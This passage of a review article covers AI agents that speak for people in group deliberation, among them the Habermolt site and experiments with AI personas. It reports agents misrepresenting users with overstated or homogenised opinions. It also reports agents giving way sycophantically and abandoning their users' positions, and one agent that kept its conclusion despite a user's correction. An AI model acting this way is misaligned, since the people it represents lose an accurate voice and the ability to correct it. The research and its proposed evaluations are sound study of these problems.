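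Replacing the whole group is a harder test because the mediator then has no human criticisms to work from. Another language model compared the new statements with those based on people's own criticisms. The small untrained model scored 13% below the highest possible score when it replaced one person and 30% below when it replaced everyone.

The finding that mediators ignore outlying criticisms seems to conflict with Tessler and colleagues' finding that minorities received extra weight. Both can be true if the mediator responds to objections that are moderate or shared by several people, but ignores one person's unusual objection.

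The agents also had an advantage over a fully independent representative, because each person had already written an opinion on the question. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulating and improving decision procedures, and do not recommend using them to replace people who are accountable for a decision.

### Habermolt

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, May 2026) describes a public website of the same name that gives agents much more freedom. The site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. A user chats with their agent, which decides what to save in a written profile. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it has enough information about. It then uses the profile to write an opinion of two to four sentences, without consulting the user. Users can also pick a topic themselves, in which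 case the agent first interviews them about it.

Each agent can read everybody's opinions, propose a statement for the whole group and rank all the proposals, but the agents don't argue with each other directly. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of statements and chooses the one that beats each of the others, if there is one. If someone later proposes a new statement, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review their rankings. A statement that a user would hate can therefore temporarily be in the middle of their agent's ranking.

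Users can edit the profile, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their agent has proposed, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows them one recent action by their agent that another language model has flagged as likely to misrepresent them.

This gives users more control over what their agent writes than the Habermas Machine's participants had over the mediator, but it also removes a check. Those participants ranked the leading statements themselves, while an agent's ranking on Habermolt stands unless its user visits the site and changes it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper on the Habermas Machine, warns that predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views.

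Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical in content. They did not ask users how accurately their agents represented them. Opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer profiles did not write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran on other systems were about as similar to each other (0.747).

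The researchers suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. This is plausible, but only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who volunteer for an interview may already have more distinctive views. Variety is also a poor measure of accuracy, because agents could write very different opinions that all misrepresent their users.

A further test compared ten ways of producing a group statement for each of ten deliberations. Two language models judged which statements best represented the agents' profiles and opinions. Both ranked the site's own method first, preferring its statements to a simple AI summary in 62% and 93% of the comparisons that counted. They disagreed about a summary written to be as specific as possible, which one judge preferred to the simple summary 26% of the time and the other 87%. The judging did not involve the users, so a statement could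 score well by matching an agent's opinion even if the agent had misrepresented its user.

Direct evidence from users is scarce because only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site's own system had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked at their agents' opinions. Those who asked for changes mostly wanted weaker claims, simpler language or a missing consideration added. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Some of this overstatement may have arisen because the site instructed agents to open with a clear claim and avoid words like "however".

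Corrections didn't always work. One user objected to an opinion about world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent accepted the historical point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction usually changed only what the agent wrote in future, not the opinions it had already submitted in similar deliberations, so a very active agent could leave its user with many old mistakes to find.

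### When agents make a group look too uniform

To measure whether agents' opinions are too similar, one must know how much the people they represent differ. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* offers a way to test this for groups. A model receives a group's profile, such as women aged 18 to 25 in American cities, and the group's answers to some survey questions. It then predicts what percentage of the group chose each answer to a new question. The score depends on how close the prediction is to the real percentages.

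The framework tests whether predictions are accurate, whether they improve when the model learns more about a group, and whether they are equally accurate for different groups. The last test matters most for fairness, because high average accuracy can hide poor predictions for a minority. The project is still piloting the framework and has not yet published a ranking of models.

Such a test would catch agents that leave out a minority's views, for example if six of ten residents want to close the street but all ten agents support closing it. But as with votes, the group's total can be right even when agents misrepresent many of its members, so a deliberation also needs a test that compares each agent with its own user.

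*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared AI personas' answers with real answers from Korean surveys. The study used 640 invented people and six models, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the main model. Two GPT-6 Sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics.

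The personas reproduced differences between groups no more reliably. In 110 comparisons where one real group supported a policy more than another, the personas got the direction right 49 times and reversed it 51 times. For example, 32% of personas aged 60 or over preferred stronger environmental penalties to voluntary efforts, the lowest share of any age group. Among real people of that age, the share was 53%, slightly higher than among people aged 19 to 29.

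Agents that have interviewed their users should do better than personas based on invented profiles. But the repeated phrases on Habermolt suggest that interviewing someone about their general values doesn't fully solve the problem. The problem is worst for people with unusual opinions, because the typical opinion that replaces theirs may be the one they joined the discussion to oppose.

### Agents that give way

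An agent that starts with the opinion of the person it represents may still abandon it. Jang and colleagues had agents hold discussions in groups of six, with three on each side, and found that 35 to 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds. The transcripts looked like good deliberation, with respectful replies and reasons for both sides. But when each agent wrote its contributions without seeing anyone else's, the groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion.

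On six of seven questions, the agents' starting opinions also had little effect on the result. Groups ended in a similar place whether the agents all started on one side, all started on the other, or were evenly split. An agent could thus move away from its user's position even when every other agent had started with the same one.

Jang and colleagues then compared agents with a real deliberation, in which a panel of South Korean citizens spent three days in 2017 discussing whether to finish two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table gives the share in favour of finishing the reactors, among those who took a side.

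| | At the start | After reading the arguments | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Agents discussing (range across six models) | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |
| Agents writing alone (range across six models) | 29–89% | 34–63% | 28–49% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, while all six models ended with a majority against. The agents knew little about each person, so their poor starting figures are unsurprising. The later shifts are more worrying, because they were much the same with and without a discussion. The panel's total stayed steady, but individual members may still have changed their opinions in both directions. The real event also had expert presentations and moderators, which the agents' discussion lacked.

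*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) found a similar problem with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 voters received balanced briefings and discussed policy. Afterwards, the voters' agreement with negative statements about the other party's supporters fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When AI personas read the briefings, their agreement fell five to seven times as much on three models, rose by 0.50 points on GPT-5.1, and hardly changed on DeepSeek V3.

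The comparison is imperfect because the voters had also talked to each other, while the personas had only read. But Wali and Tayyab also tried replacing the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The personas' hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than three times the change among real voters. Much of the apparent persuasion may therefore have nothing to do with the arguments.

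Agents may also give way because their training rewards agreement. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy in debates between agents as putting harmony ahead of an agent's assigned task, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training models to be agreeable could make them concede too early. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents debated a constitution, and one was assigned to oppose the rest. In two of the six model families tested, that agent agreed with the others from the start.

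The number of agents that agree can also be misleading. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) found that when models gave up their answers to factual questions after every other agent disagreed, their internal activity often still contained the fact behind the original answer. The study used fairly small models and questions with right answers, so the same may not be true of political opinions in stronger models.

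### Conceding when the user would

Jang and colleagues found that one line restating an agent's starting position made it much less likely to change sides, in all six models. But people in the Habermas Machine experiments often changed their minds, so an agent that never changed its position would also misrepresent some of them. Ideally, an agent would change its position in response to the arguments that would have convinced its user.

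Current models are poor at recognising which arguments would change a person's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people explain an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Each model played the person who had written the post and judged whether each reply would change their view. The models were right 54 to 59% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, because half of the replies had changed the real person's view.

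The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to convince the real person, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 60% of those that had succeeded. Replies that introduced new material convinced people more often, whereas the models more often accepted replies that stayed close to the original post. The models had no information about each person beyond that post, so an agent with a detailed profile might do better.

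Until agents improve, users could decide in advance which points their agent may concede, as the sellers in Liu's negotiations set prices below which the agent had to ask them. Mara could tell her agent that deliveries are essential and that it may compromise on everything else. It would then have to ask her before accepting a statement that didn't mention deliveries. This would work less well for objections that occur to her only after she reads someone else's argument.

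None of these experiments had the same people deliberate both in person and through agents. Researchers could have the agents discuss a question first, without showing anyone the result, and then have their users discuss it themselves. Everyone would rate both final statements without knowing which was which, and mark anything their agent had written that they would take back. Researchers could also calculate the weight each statement gave to minority opinions, as Tessler and colleagues did, to see whether people in the minority lose influence when agents speak for them.
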